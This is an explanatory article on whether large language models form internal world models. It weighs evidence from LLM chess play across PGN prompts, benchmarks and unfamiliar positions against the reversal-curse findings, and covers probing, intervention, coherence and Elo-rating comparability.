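# Whether large language models build world models: the evidence from chess and from reversed facts

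## Background: two findings of September 2023 and what counts as a world model

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers disagree about what such a network learns. It may learn only which words tend to follow others. Or it may build a world model, an internal representation of the situation a text describes and how that situation changes, which it uses to make its predictions. Two findings that appeared three days apart in September 2023 supported opposite views. One was that a language model played chess well, and the other was that language models that had learned a fact stated in one order could not recall it in the reverse order.

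On 18 September OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a text rather than holding a conversation. The same night Slatton (2023) reported on social media that it played chess at about 1800 Elo, roughly the level of a strong club player. He gave it the moves so far, formatted as the record of a grandmaster game. It beat the chess program Stockfish at a setting he estimated at 1700 and lost to it at one he estimated at 2000. Strong chess programs had existed for decades, but Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, pointed out that until that week a learning system had to be explicitly designed for the game, with its makers telling it about the board, the pieces and the goal and then training it by having it play itself.

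Many readers took the report as proof of a world model, because they thought no system could choose good legal moves through a whole game without keeping track of the pieces. Some presented it to Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as a refutation of their scepticism about what language models grasp of the world. Others were more cautious. A reply in Slatton's thread questioned how far the skill would generalise, given how fragile these models are on inputs unlike their training data. *Debunking the Chessboard*, a blog post whose author went on to test the 1800 figure, praised Marcus for answering the "crazy over-claims" of GPT's admirers.

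On 21 September, Berglund, Tong and colleagues posted the first version of *The Reversal Curse* (2023), which the machine-learning conference ICLR published in 2024. They further trained existing models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name.

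Berglund and colleagues called this a basic failure of logical deduction, since "B is A" follows from "A is B", but they immediately qualified the phrase. GPT-4 can reverse a fact that is in its prompt, so the models can make the inference. It is also impossible to test directly what a model has deduced, because its training rewards predicting what people would write. They more carefully described the failure as a missed pattern. Texts that state a fact in one order often state it in the other order too, so a good learner would have raised the probability of the reversed sentence.

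Marcus took the result as vindication. He wrote that neural networks "remain pointillistic masses of blurry memory" and that their answers depend on the exact wording of the question and on what was in the training set. He traced the point to a 1988 critique by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that a mind able to think of *a* in relation to *b* can also think of *b* in relation to *a*. *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?*, a blog post of October 2023, offered a milder interpretation, that the curse affects how networks look up knowledge but not their ability to reason.

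### Weights, context and activations

The models in both findings are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from the lists at earlier positions to the list at each position. The network computes a probability for every token that could come next from the final list.

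Training adjusts the network so that the token that really came next receives a higher probability. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, next-token prediction maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training sets and in which its lasting knowledge resides. Other objectives are possible. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of BERT, a 2018 model with a different training task, and judges that such tasks would probably lead to representations with similar properties. Developers can also resume training later on a smaller set of texts, a step called fine-tuning, and this changes the weights again.

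A model's weights stay fixed while it answers. The context (the prompt and whatever the model has written so far) changes, as do the activations, the temporary values that the network computes as it reads. Since a chess position changes with each move, any representation of it must be in the activations. The rules of chess, which the prompt does not state, must come from the weights. In the reversal experiments, fine-tuning had put the invented facts into the weights, and the context held only the question. So the chess result concerns a position that the model could work out from its context, while the reversal result concerns recall of facts stored in its weights.

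### Chess notation, legal moves and Elo

Slatton's prompt used PGN (Portable Game Notation), which lists the moves of a game in order. For example, "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" means that White advanced the king's pawn two squares, Black did the same, and White moved a knight to the square f3. A header names the players and often gives their ratings. OpenAI included PGN games in GPT-4's training data, according to a passage from one of its papers that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog.

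The other common notation, FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation), describes a single position. It lists the contents of the board row by row, using a letter for each piece and a digit for each run of empty squares, followed by whose turn it is, which castling moves remain available, and a few counters. FEN therefore records the world state, meaning the facts that hold at one moment, directly. A reader of PGN has to reconstruct that state by following the moves from the start. A legal move is one that the rules permit in the current position, which depends on more than the piece being moved. For example, a bishop with a clear diagonal may still be unable to move because moving would expose its own king to capture, so a system that has lost track of the position will eventually propose an illegal move.

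Elo ratings put players on a scale by their results. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

For a player rated 1800 against one rated 1400, the exponent is −1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91 points per game. The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so a rating is meaningful only relative to the pool of players that produced it, and 1800 on a website may not mean the same strength as 1800 in tournaments. An 1800 player should score about 64 per cent against an opponent rated 1700 and 24 per cent against one rated 2000. A few games against two such opponents therefore give only a rough estimate of a player's rating.

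### The older dispute over surface statistics

These findings entered a debate that was already several years old. In *Climbing towards NLU*, a position paper on natural language understanding, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on form, the words themselves, cannot in principle learn meaning, which links words to something outside language. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. From the statistics of their messages, it learns to imitate one of them well enough for small talk. When the other, facing a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never encountered the things the words refer to. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave this position its slogan when they described language models as "stochastic parrots", which stitch together forms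 from their training data according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning.

Chess is an odd test of that argument. For most purposes, the meaning of a chess move is its effect on the position, and the position follows from the list of moves and the rules. A reader can therefore work out the situation from the text alone, which is not true of a message about a bear. Even if a language model represented chess positions faithfully, Bender and Koller could still be right about most of language.

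Bowman (2023) argued the opposing view in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, five months before the chess report. He held that the models develop internal representations of the world "to some extent", and cited work on colour words, objects in stories and board games. He granted that they do so only weakly and sporadically, and most clearly in the largest models. In his view, calling them statistical next-word predictors may be technically correct, but it misleads about what they have learned in order to predict. He also wrote that these representations let models reason at a level of abstraction that is insensitive to the precise linguistic form of the text. That claim is especially relevant to the reversal curse, because the order in which a sentence mentions two names is a plain feature of form.

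Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, warn against settling the matter from the training objective alone. They call it a "Re-description Fallacy" to describe what a model does as next-token prediction and treat that description as an account of its inner workings. They also borrow from linguistics the distinction between performance, what a system does on a test, and competence, the capacity the test is meant to reveal. A model may perform well without using the capacity in question, so the chess games are not conclusive evidence of a world model. It may also have the capacity and fail for an unrelated reason, as a person who knows the grammar of a language still makes slips when tired, so the failed reversals are not conclusive evidence against one. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026)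 still describes the dispute over world models as central to research on language processing.

### Four claims under one name

Part of the difficulty is that "world model" is used in different senses. In modern machine learning, the term owes much to Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), in which one network learns a compressed representation of a game environment and a smaller one uses it to choose actions. A 2026 survey, also titled *World Models*, keeps to this usage, in which a world model predicts how an environment evolves and how that depends on an agent's actions. Researchers build such models deliberately, whereas the question with language models is whether something similar arises unplanned. The term is used more loosely in that debate. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that it has no precise definition, and Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and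 widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, writes that although he and LeCun both stress the need for world models, he is not clear how LeCun defines them.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition that researchers can test. It covers how a network represents a state, but not whether the network can simulate actions. Applying it requires looking inside the network, because accurate predictions alone don't show that a network has a world model. A programmer could write a table listing every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe with the resulting board, and the program would predict perfectly without anything worth calling a model of the game. Chess has too many sequences for such a table, so a system that plays whole games must compress what it has learned, but it could do that with a large collection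 of rules of thumb. The paper's criteria, together with two further requirements from other researchers, yield four claims of increasing strength.

The weakest is that the state is decodable. A probe, a small classifier trained for the purpose, can read from the activations which piece stands on each square. In Li and colleagues' notation, a world $W$, here the games of chess, produces data through an observation function $\alpha$, here the writing down of the moves, and the first part of the network, $f_1$, turns the data into activations. The activations contain a model of the world if there is a simple function $g$, the probe, such that

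$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

for every game $w$, where $\varphi(w)$ is the simplified description of interest, such as the contents of the 64 squares. Reading the squares off the activations then gives the same answer as looking at the board. In practice a good approximation is enough. The probe has to be simple, often just a weighted sum, because the moves determine the position, and a powerful enough probe could work out the board by itself from any record of them. It would count against the claim if the probe did no better on the model's activations than a comparable probe did on the raw text, or on the activations of a network with random weights. Li and colleagues exclude one more trivial case, in which the output already contains the state, as it would if the training task were to draw the board.

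A model may not use the information that a probe can decode from its activations. Millière and Buckner compare such information to letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same objection to reading too much into probe results. Testing the stronger claim that the model causally uses the state requires an intervention. The experimenter alters the activations so that the probe now decodes, say, an empty square where a knight stood. If the model relies on that representation, it should stop proposing moves by that knight and otherwise play as the altered position requires. Output that stays the same, or changes in ways that do not match the edit, counts against causal use. However, a single failed edit is weaker evidence than it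 seems. Li and colleagues note that a transformer may read and write the same information at several layers, so an effective intervention may have to change more than one of them. A successful edit does not show that the model relies only on the state representation, since a network can combine one with unrelated shortcuts.

Coherence is a further requirement on how the states of different games relate to one another. The openings "1. Nf3 Nf6 2. Nc3" and "1. Nc3 Nf6 2. Nf3" lead to the same position, and a coherent state representation treats them alike. It must also distinguish positions that only look the same. After "1. e4 e5" both sides may still castle later in the game. After "1. e4 e5 2. Ke2 Ke7 3. Ke1 Ke8" the pieces are on the same squares, but neither side may ever castle because both kings have moved. If $s(h)$ is the position after a history $h$, and $C(h)$ is the set of continuations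 that the model accepts as legal, then coherence requires $C(h) = C(h')$ whenever $s(h) = s(h')$, and different sets when the positions permit different continuations. A model violates this if it accepts a continuation after one route to a position and rejects it after another. It may still assign the continuation different probabilities, because the route also carries information about the players, which helps a model trained to predict human games. A model can still confuse rare histories of this kind even when a probe scores well on ordinary games and an intervention succeeds in them.

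Most people who say "world model" in conversation probably mean an even stronger claim, that the system can use its representation for questions and situations unlike those in its training. A person who has followed a chess game can say which piece stands on e4, continue from a diagram, or adapt when someone changes a rule. Li and colleagues observe that arguments about how a system works are often about whether it will perform well beyond the current test. The claim is harder to support when a model that plays well from a move list fails on the same position in another notation, or cannot answer a plain question about a board that its moves show it is tracking.

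The reversal curse looks like exactly this kind of failure, since the models had the fact but could not use it to answer a question asked in the reverse direction. But the curse is evidence against flexible use of facts stored in the weights. A model could show it and still represent the game in its prompt in a way that is decodable, causally used and even coherent. Li and colleagues allow for such unevenness with the notion of a local world model, which operates only for some kinds of input. They speculate that this is the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

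## Chess games played by general-purpose language models

Before gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came out, Slatton had reported that GPT models could not play chess. He had tried to build a bot of about 1000 Elo from GPT-4, giving it long instructions and descriptions of the board and letting it reason in writing before each move. The bot lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. With the new model, he supplied only the PGN record, a format he credited to another user. He entered Stockfish's moves by hand and let the model write its own.

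The model attempted no illegal moves. In the game it won, it sacrificed material in the opening and finished by checkmating with its king and a pawn, while letting its opponent promote a pawn to no effect. In the games it lost against the stronger setting, it could often predict the move Stockfish would play to punish its latest mistake. Slatton concluded that a little search, in which the model checks likely replies before choosing a move, would raise its rating above 2000. The predictions also show that the model could identify a bad move once it was in the game record, but did not apply that knowledge when choosing the move.

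Slatton took his result to support a claim by OpenAI's Boris Power that GPT-4 had a rating of about 1800. Power had added that he thought nothing had been published. Another user in the thread then automated the test and ran 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4. This user also estimated a rating of about 1800, and found that 99.7 per cent of some 8,000 moves were legal.

### Two replications

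Carlini connected the model to the chess site Lichess, where anyone could play it. The header of his PGN prompt named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, with ratings of 2900 and 2800. He did not estimate the model's rating, but he saw no invalid move in at least a few thousand. The closest case involved castling, which PGN writes as O-O on the king's side and O-O-O on the queen's side. After an opponent castled kingside, the model continued the text with "-O", which changed the opponent's move to queenside castling. Carlini's program had left no space after the move, so this was a reasonable continuation of the text and not a sign that the model had lost track of the board.

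Carlini stressed that the model continues game records rather than trying to win. He showed this with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. A player who wants to win should respond by developing the other pieces. The model instead brought out its own king, one of the worst replies available, probably because people who play the Bongcloud are rarely serious and their opponents often copy it.

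The computer scientist Mathieu Acher ran the larger test and described it in *Debunking the Chessboard*. He collected more than 850 games by four OpenAI models. One of them, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played 439 games against Stockfish at settings with estimated ratings from 1300 to 2000. Acher computed the model's rating by averaging its opponents' ratings and adding a correction that the international chess federation, FIDE, tabulates for each percentage score. The model scored 38 per cent in the 369 games without an illegal move, for a rating of 1743. Counting the other 70 games as losses lowered the score to 32 per cent and the rating to 1696.

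The rating also depended on the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. With all games counted, the model reached 1742 at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token, but only 1519 at 0.8. Acher considered temperature 0 fairer and estimated the rating at 1750, give or take 50. A different header, with other names and lower ratings, made no clear difference, so he found no "magic prompt". However, both headers listed players of grandmaster strength, and he did not try one that listed beginners.

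Acher found illegal output in 16 per cent of the games but in only 0.3 per cent of the moves. These figures are compatible because errors accumulate over a game. If each move has a probability $p$ of being illegal, the chance of at least one illegal move in $n$ moves is

$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

which for $p = 0.003$ and $n = 50$, the average length of these games, comes to about 14 per cent. Reports of a model that "almost never" plays an illegal move and of one that fails in every sixth game can therefore describe the same play.

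In 53 of the 70 games with these errors, the model wrote "1-0", the PGN notation for a win by White, or the beginning of it, instead of a move. It was nearly always playing Black, and when Acher checked 48 of these positions with Stockfish, White had a forced mate or a large advantage in 44. The header had already given the result as 1-0, so the model did not need to work out who would win, but it stopped at points where a human player might well have resigned. In other games it promoted a pawn without naming the new piece, or began a comment where a move should have been. Excluding all these cases, which were not chess mistakes, illegal moves remained in 1.4 per cent of games.

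The genuine mistakes are better evidence of whether the model tracks the board. Of the eight that Acher examined, three involved moving a piece that was shielding its king from attack, and three involved moving a piece through an occupied square. In another, a pawn captured a pawn of its own side, and in the last, a piece moved to a square it could not reach. At least six of the eight moves would therefore have looked legal to someone who knew where the moving piece stood but overlooked another piece. Eight cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are what one would expect from a model that tracks the board well but imperfectly.

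The other models did much worse. GPT-4 broke the rules in 30 of 94 games against Stockfish, almost always by making an actual illegal move, and Acher put its rating at around 1300. The chat model gpt-3.5-turbo failed in 28 of 30 games. An older completion model, text-davinci-003, failed in 72 of 73 games, including some against an opponent that moved at random. The chess ability was therefore not shared by all of OpenAI's models, or by all models that complete text.

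### The same position by another route

A conventional chess engine chooses its move from the current position, regardless of the moves that led there. Carlini tested whether gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct does the same. He took puzzles from the Lichess database, which are positions from real games where the solver must find the best line of play, and gave the model the moves that led to each position. He then gave it the same puzzles with different histories, written by a program that constructs a legal game ending in any given position. These histories were full of moves that no sensible player would make, such as leaving a queen where a pawn could take it. The model did only about half as well with them.

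Carlini offered two explanations. The strange moves may have made the game look like one between weak players, so the model predicted the kind of move a weak player would make. In that case, it could still have represented the position correctly. Alternatively, the strange moves may have caused the model to represent the position incorrectly.

The two explanations imply different rates of illegal moves. A model that imitates weak players should keep making legal moves, since weak players mostly do, while a model that has lost track of the pieces should make more illegal ones. Carlini's scoring cannot separate the two, because he counted both invalid moves and legal but wrong moves as failures. Acher tested the model against an opponent that moved at random. The model won 44 of the 45 games that contained no illegal output and drew the other. It produced illegal output in 16 further games,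 but he classed all of it as accidental, mostly unfinished promotions. The opponent's nonsensical moves were therefore not enough to make the model lose track of the pieces. This favours the first explanation, although the games were short and only one side played nonsense. Other researchers have since tested models on positions built to be unfamiliar.

### Training data and prompt format

OpenAI has not disclosed what it trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on, and the best evidence is about GPT-4. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper about training strong models on the judgements of weaker ones, reports in its appendix that the PGN games in GPT-4's training data came only from players rated 1800 or higher. Training on such games would explain how a model could learn to play well without any reward for winning, because the most probable next move in a game between competent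 players is usually a competent one.

This threshold matches the rating of 1800 that Slatton reported, but that may be a coincidence. The threshold is a minimum, so the average player in the collection was stronger. The statement is also about GPT-4, which played far worse in Acher's tests than the smaller gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The smaller model may have learned from the same collection, but that is a guess. One forum commenter's estimate that chess makes up 1 to 4 per cent of the documents in OpenAI's training data is also a guess.

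The same paper also tested models on chess puzzles, giving them the moves leading to a position and asking for the best next move. Models in the GPT-4 family were good at this before fine-tuning, and larger ones were better. Fine-tuning only on easy puzzles raised their average accuracy but did not help on puzzles rated above 2000. A plausible interpretation is that fine-tuning mostly taught the models to give the best move instead of predicting a typical one, and added little chess knowledge.

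Some people suspected that OpenAI had secretly connected the model to a chess engine. The model's games make this unlikely. An engine would not answer the Bongcloud by bringing out its own king, play a position worse because of the moves that led to it, or start writing a comment in the middle of a game.

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight compared 13 models against Stockfish at its lowest setting. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) found the results largely as expected, on the view that a language model has no concept of the state of a board, with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the one surprise. According to a forum summary, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, the blogger considered four explanations:

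- Large models learn chess from their general training, and the later training that turns them into assistants destroys the skill.
- OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games than other models.
- Differences in the design of the networks matter.
- Different kinds of training data compete, so that a model learns chess well only if chess makes up a large enough share.

Dynomight's comparison suggested that assistant training was not the whole cause, because in other companies' model families the versions without it were not much better than the chat versions. However, a commenter pointed out that Dynomight had prompted these untuned models with instructions, which suit them badly, so the test may have understated their ability.

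A week later Dynomight published further experiments, which Willison (2024) summarised in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*. Two changes to the prompt brought the chat model GPT-4o almost up to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. One was to include three examples of a game record with a valid next move. The other, which Dynomight called "regurgitation", was to have the model repeat the whole list of moves before adding its own. Repeating the list adds no information about the position, so if it makes the model play much better, the model must already have had most of the skill, and the chat format must have kept the model from using it. Willison noted that no model from another company had yet shown any talent for chess, and he attributed this to OpenAI's training data.

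The results suggest that a model needs to have been trained on many game records, and that it plays best when the prompt resembles them. An experiment in the post *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) fits this conclusion. The post describes fine-tuning gpt-3.5-turbo to play chess in two formats that contained the same moves. The model played much better when the moves formed a single block than when they alternated between the user's and the assistant's messages, so additional training on chess did not make up for an unsuitable format.

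Earlier claims that chat models could play chess also depended on the prompt. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reported that ChatGPT, when correctly prompted, played at around 1000 Elo and made legal moves for the first 20 to 30 moves, after which its play tended to break down.

This sensitivity to format counts against flexible use of a world model, but not against the narrower claim that the model represents the board while it reads an ordinary PGN record. It also means that a poor result in one format is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

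### Tournaments and leaderboards

Later benchmarks mostly do not use PGN records. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) lets the model ask for a diagram of the board and a list of the legal moves before it chooses, but does not show it the earlier moves. After an invalid move, the model receives an error message with the position in FEN and may try again. It loses the game after three failed attempts or ten exchanges without a move. In the first stage, each model plays 30 games as Black against an opponent that moves at random.

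Most models could not reliably beat even this opponent. The 29 models without special training in reasoning won 0.7 per cent of their games on average, and 72 per cent of the games ended because the model failed to follow the instructions. GPT-4o followed them and picked legal moves from a list, but it could not force checkmate and drew 90 per cent of its games, most of which ran close to the limit of 100 moves a side. The 15 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, won 45 per cent on average, and OpenAI's o3 won every game at medium effort.

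The strongest models then played the chess engine Komodo Dragon, whose settings have estimated ratings on the scale of the site chess.com. At low reasoning effort, o3 was rated about 758, compared with an average of 611 for the site's players. By the Elo formula, its score of 72 per cent against a setting rated 750 would alone imply a rating of about 910, while its score of 3 per cent against one rated 1375 would imply about 770. The researchers also counted technical failures such as timeouts against the model in these games, so the rating partly measures how reliably the service ran.

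Varying the set-up had large effects. Against the random mover, o4-mini at low effort improved its score from 73 to 97 per cent when the board and the legal moves were put directly in the prompt. Giving the position in FEN instead of a diagram raised it from 73 to 95 per cent. With FEN but no list of legal moves, o4-mini scored 87 per cent, whereas Grok 3 Mini fell from 63 to 37. Each figure comes from 30 games, so differences of a few points mean little, but a drop as large as Grok's is hard to attribute to chance.

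These results show how well a model chooses moves and follows a procedure, but they provide little evidence about whether it can keep track of a game, because the benchmark gives it the current position at every turn. Saplin, who built the original version of the benchmark, asked whether a list of legal moves might reduce the game to picking an item from a list.

The live version of the benchmark shows rapid improvement. In September 2025, Saplin reported in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player. By April 2026, according to Doroshenko (2026) in the newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with a rating of 1511, ahead of GPT-5 at medium effort with 1087. That gap gives Gemini an expected score of about 92 per cent against GPT-5. Doroshenko also covered another leaderboard, which rates "Continuation" and "Reasoning" separately,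 and listed Gemini 3 Pro Preview first in continuation with 1810 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first in reasoning with 1869. In 2024 only OpenAI's models had seemed to play chess well, but by April 2026 Google's did too.

Language models have played chess against one another on Google's Kaggle Game Arena since 2025. In a 2026 update, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Google ranked its own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at the top. It wrote that the models rely on pattern recognition and intuition rather than brute-force calculation, and that their written reasoning uses familiar ideas such as piece mobility. That reasoning shows which concepts the models can put into words but does not establish how they chose their moves, since a model trained on annotated games could produce fluent commentary however it chose them.

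Language models still make basic errors in other tests. In *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess* (August 2025), Acher used a four-move sequence to lead both versions into an illegal move, though he cautioned that this was a very specific example. By then, GPT-5 was among the best players on Saplin's leaderboard, where it could request the legal moves.

*ChessBench* (2026), a benchmark summary that the chatbot Claude wrote in July, makes the stronger claim that the central weakness of current models is their failure to maintain an adequate internal model of the board. The main evidence is that Claude Opus made legal moves 8 per cent of the time without a list of them and 73 per cent of the time with one. But the list saves the model from both working out where the pieces are and applying the rules to them, so the improvement could come from either. Even with the list, the model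 gave an illegal move 27 per cent of the time. In those cases it failed to copy an item from the list, which a better internal board would not necessarily prevent. Some of the failures without the list may have had the same cause.

### Why the ratings do not form one scale

The ratings reported for language models, including 1800 in 2023 and 758 in 2025, come from tests too different to show whether the models got better or worse. Some of the ratings are not based on games. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) gave each model 1,000 puzzles, with a short text description of the board, and converted the results into an "adjusted Elo". GPT-4o reached 1790, close to Slatton's figure for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, although 12.7 per cent of its answers were illegal. If it made illegal moves at that rate in ordinary games, it would complete fewer than one in 200 forty-move games.

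| Test | What the model receives | Treatment of illegal moves | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slatton | PGN record of the game | None occurred | Stockfish settings, estimated at 1700 and 2000 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, about 1800 |
| *Debunking the Chessboard* | PGN record of the game | Game counts as a loss, or is left out | Stockfish settings, estimated at 1300 to 2000 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, about 1750 |
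| *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* | Text description of one position | Reported as a separate percentage | Puzzles | GPT-4o, 1790 |
| Kolasani and colleagues | Board and legal moves on request, no earlier moves | Loss after three failed attempts | Komodo Dragon, on the chess.com scale | o3 at low effort, 758 |

The same quality of play would earn different ratings in these tests because they use different pools of players, and according to the notes to the *LLM Chess* leaderboard, a chess.com rating is not comparable with a FIDE one. For example, Maia-1100 is a neural network trained to play like a human rated about 1100. In *Chess Playing on Maia 1100*, a table on the website Wizwand, it has a rating of 1979 because most of the other players in that pool are language models that it beats easily. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1450 in the same table, but it played only four games,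 so its true rating in the pool could be anywhere from about 970 to 1930.

The rating also depends on how illegal moves are treated. In Acher's data, the treatment shifted the rating by only 47 points because games with illegal moves were fairly rare. For GPT-4, which made illegal moves in a third of its games, the shift was 66 points, and it would have been larger if the model had been winning the games it finished. For a model that makes illegal moves in most games, the rating may measure little except how many attempts the model is allowed.

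Comparisons within one set-up are much safer, because the difference is real whatever scale is used. For example, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct outplays text-davinci-003 with the same prompt and against the same engine, and GPT-4o improves after three examples.

### From good play to a represented board

Only the games played from PGN records bear on world state, since in them the model never sees the board. Recall of recorded games can explain the model's openings, which thousands of those games share, but not much more. A typical chess position allows about thirty legal moves, so after ten moves each the possible continuations far outnumber the games anyone has recorded. Carlini played a few dozen games that reached positions no online game had contained, and the model still played well. Acher's games lasted 50 moves on average and up to 174, and he found no sign that the model had more trouble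 making legal moves as games went on. In new positions, the model must somehow generalise from the games it has seen.

Many rules of thumb together might be enough to produce a legal move nearly every time. One such rule is that a knight last recorded on f3 is probably still there unless a later move captured on that square. PGN makes this harder because it usually gives only the kind of piece and its destination square. If two knights could reach d2 but one of them cannot leave its square without exposing the king, the notation is "Nd2", and a reader has to work out which knight moved. A system that follows hundreds of such moves correctly needs something close to the true position, but it could still rely on shortcuts that fail only in positions that are rare in ordinary games.

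A high rate of legal moves is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because most moves that a strong player would consider are legal and the game records the model trained on contain no illegal moves. Positions in which a natural-looking move is illegal are a better test. Most of the eight mistakes Acher found were in such positions, but he did not count how often the model played a legal move in them, so its reliability there cannot be determined from his data.

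A chess rating cannot settle whether a language model has a world model, because systems that work differently can earn the same rating. Stockfish at a weakened setting and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct can score equally well against the same opponents. Stockfish stores the exact position and calculates variations but is set to play below its full strength, whereas the language model predicts the next piece of text in a single pass through its layers. A low rating is just as ambiguous, because it can result from losing track of the position, from poor judgement in a position that the model represents correctly, from imitation of weak players or from a prompt in an unhelpful format. An observer would have drawn opposite conclusions about GPT-4o from its games before and after Dynomight changed the prompt, although the model's weights were the same.

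## Chess in unfamiliar positions and under changed rules

The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a player who knows them may choose a weak move in an unfamiliar position but should not choose an illegal one. A system that relies on patterns from recorded games may have learned that a bishop on b5 often captures a knight on c6, but such a pattern produces legal moves only in positions similar to those it came from. A model's rate of illegal moves in unfamiliar positions is therefore better evidence of whether it has learned the rules than its playing strength is.

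Carlini's puzzles with invented histories were an early test of this kind, but he counted illegal moves and weak moves together. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, counted them separately in 1,500 positions.

### Common positions, random moves and random placements

The positions fall into three classes of 500. The common positions are openings that each occur at least 1,000 times in a Lichess database of more than 2.7 million games between players rated 2200 or higher. For the random-move positions, a program played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any resulting position that was in the database. These positions keep most of their pieces and still look somewhat like openings. For the random placements, the program put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random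 squares. Hardly any of these positions could arise in a real game.

The models received each position in FEN and had to return the best move with a short justification. Pleiss and colleagues measured the quality of a move by its centipawn loss, where a centipawn is a hundredth of the value of a pawn. If $e_{\text{before}}$ and $e_{\text{after}}$ are Stockfish's evaluations for the moving player before and after the move, the loss is

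$$\ell = \min\big(\max(0,\ e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}),\ 1000\big).$$

The best move has a loss of zero, and a move that simply gives away a knight has a loss of about 300. An illegal move counts as 1,000, the same as a move that allows checkmate, so the average loss mixes rule-breaking with poor judgement. For example, GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting had an average loss of 463, of which 338 came from illegal moves, made in 33.8 per cent of positions.

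The illegal-move rates are easier to interpret. Each model gave its move in two notations, the usual one (Nf3) and one that names the starting and ending squares (g1f3). The GPT figures in the table use the second notation, and the others use the first.

| Model | Common positions | Random-move positions | Random placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (chat model) | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
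| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

In the random-move positions, GPT-5 at minimal effort had an illegal-move rate of about 29 per cent in the usual notation and 21 per cent in the other. Some of the "illegal" moves are therefore errors of notation, such as failing to specify which of two knights should move. But the rates rise from class to class in both notations.

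In one of the random placements, White is in check and has a pawn on b7 that is about to promote. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn and GPT-5 at minimal effort captured with a knight, but both moves left the king in check. GPT-4o moved the pawn from b7 to g7, although pawns cannot move sideways. GPT-5 at moderate effort answered the check with a legal capture that lost 992 centipawns. Stockfish would have moved the king out of check and kept a large advantage.

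Move quality followed the same pattern as legality. When Pleiss and colleagues excluded illegal moves, GPT-5 at minimal effort lost about 26 centipawns per move in common positions, roughly a quarter of what random legal moves lost. In random placements, none of the GPT models without substantial reasoning did better than random legal moves. The researchers concluded that current models lack a robust, general representation of the chess world and depend on patterns tied to familiar positions. They consider the illegal moves stronger evidence than the weak ones, because good moves may simply be harder to find in a strange position.

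They also note that Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess engine, made no illegal moves in any class. This comparison is uninformative because the engine's conventional code generates the legal moves and the network only helps choose among them.

### The effect of checks

Besides being unfamiliar, random placements leave the player to move in check far more often, in 54 per cent of positions compared with 3.4 per cent of the random-move positions and 0.4 per cent of the common ones. A player in check usually has few legal moves, and one who overlooks the check will nearly always make an illegal move. According to an appendix to the paper, positions with a check account for 57 to 97 per cent of the illegal moves in random placements, depending on the model.

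This weakens the argument that the rules are equally easy to apply everywhere. A model that missed every check could still appear almost faultless in the common positions, since only two of the 500 would expose the problem. Some of the rise in illegal moves may therefore come from a weakness that is also present in ordinary positions but rarely matters there. The weakness would still be serious, because having to answer a check is one of the most basic rules of chess. FEN may also make checks easier to miss, since a reader has to find the attack on the king, while PGN normally marks a checking move with a plus sign.

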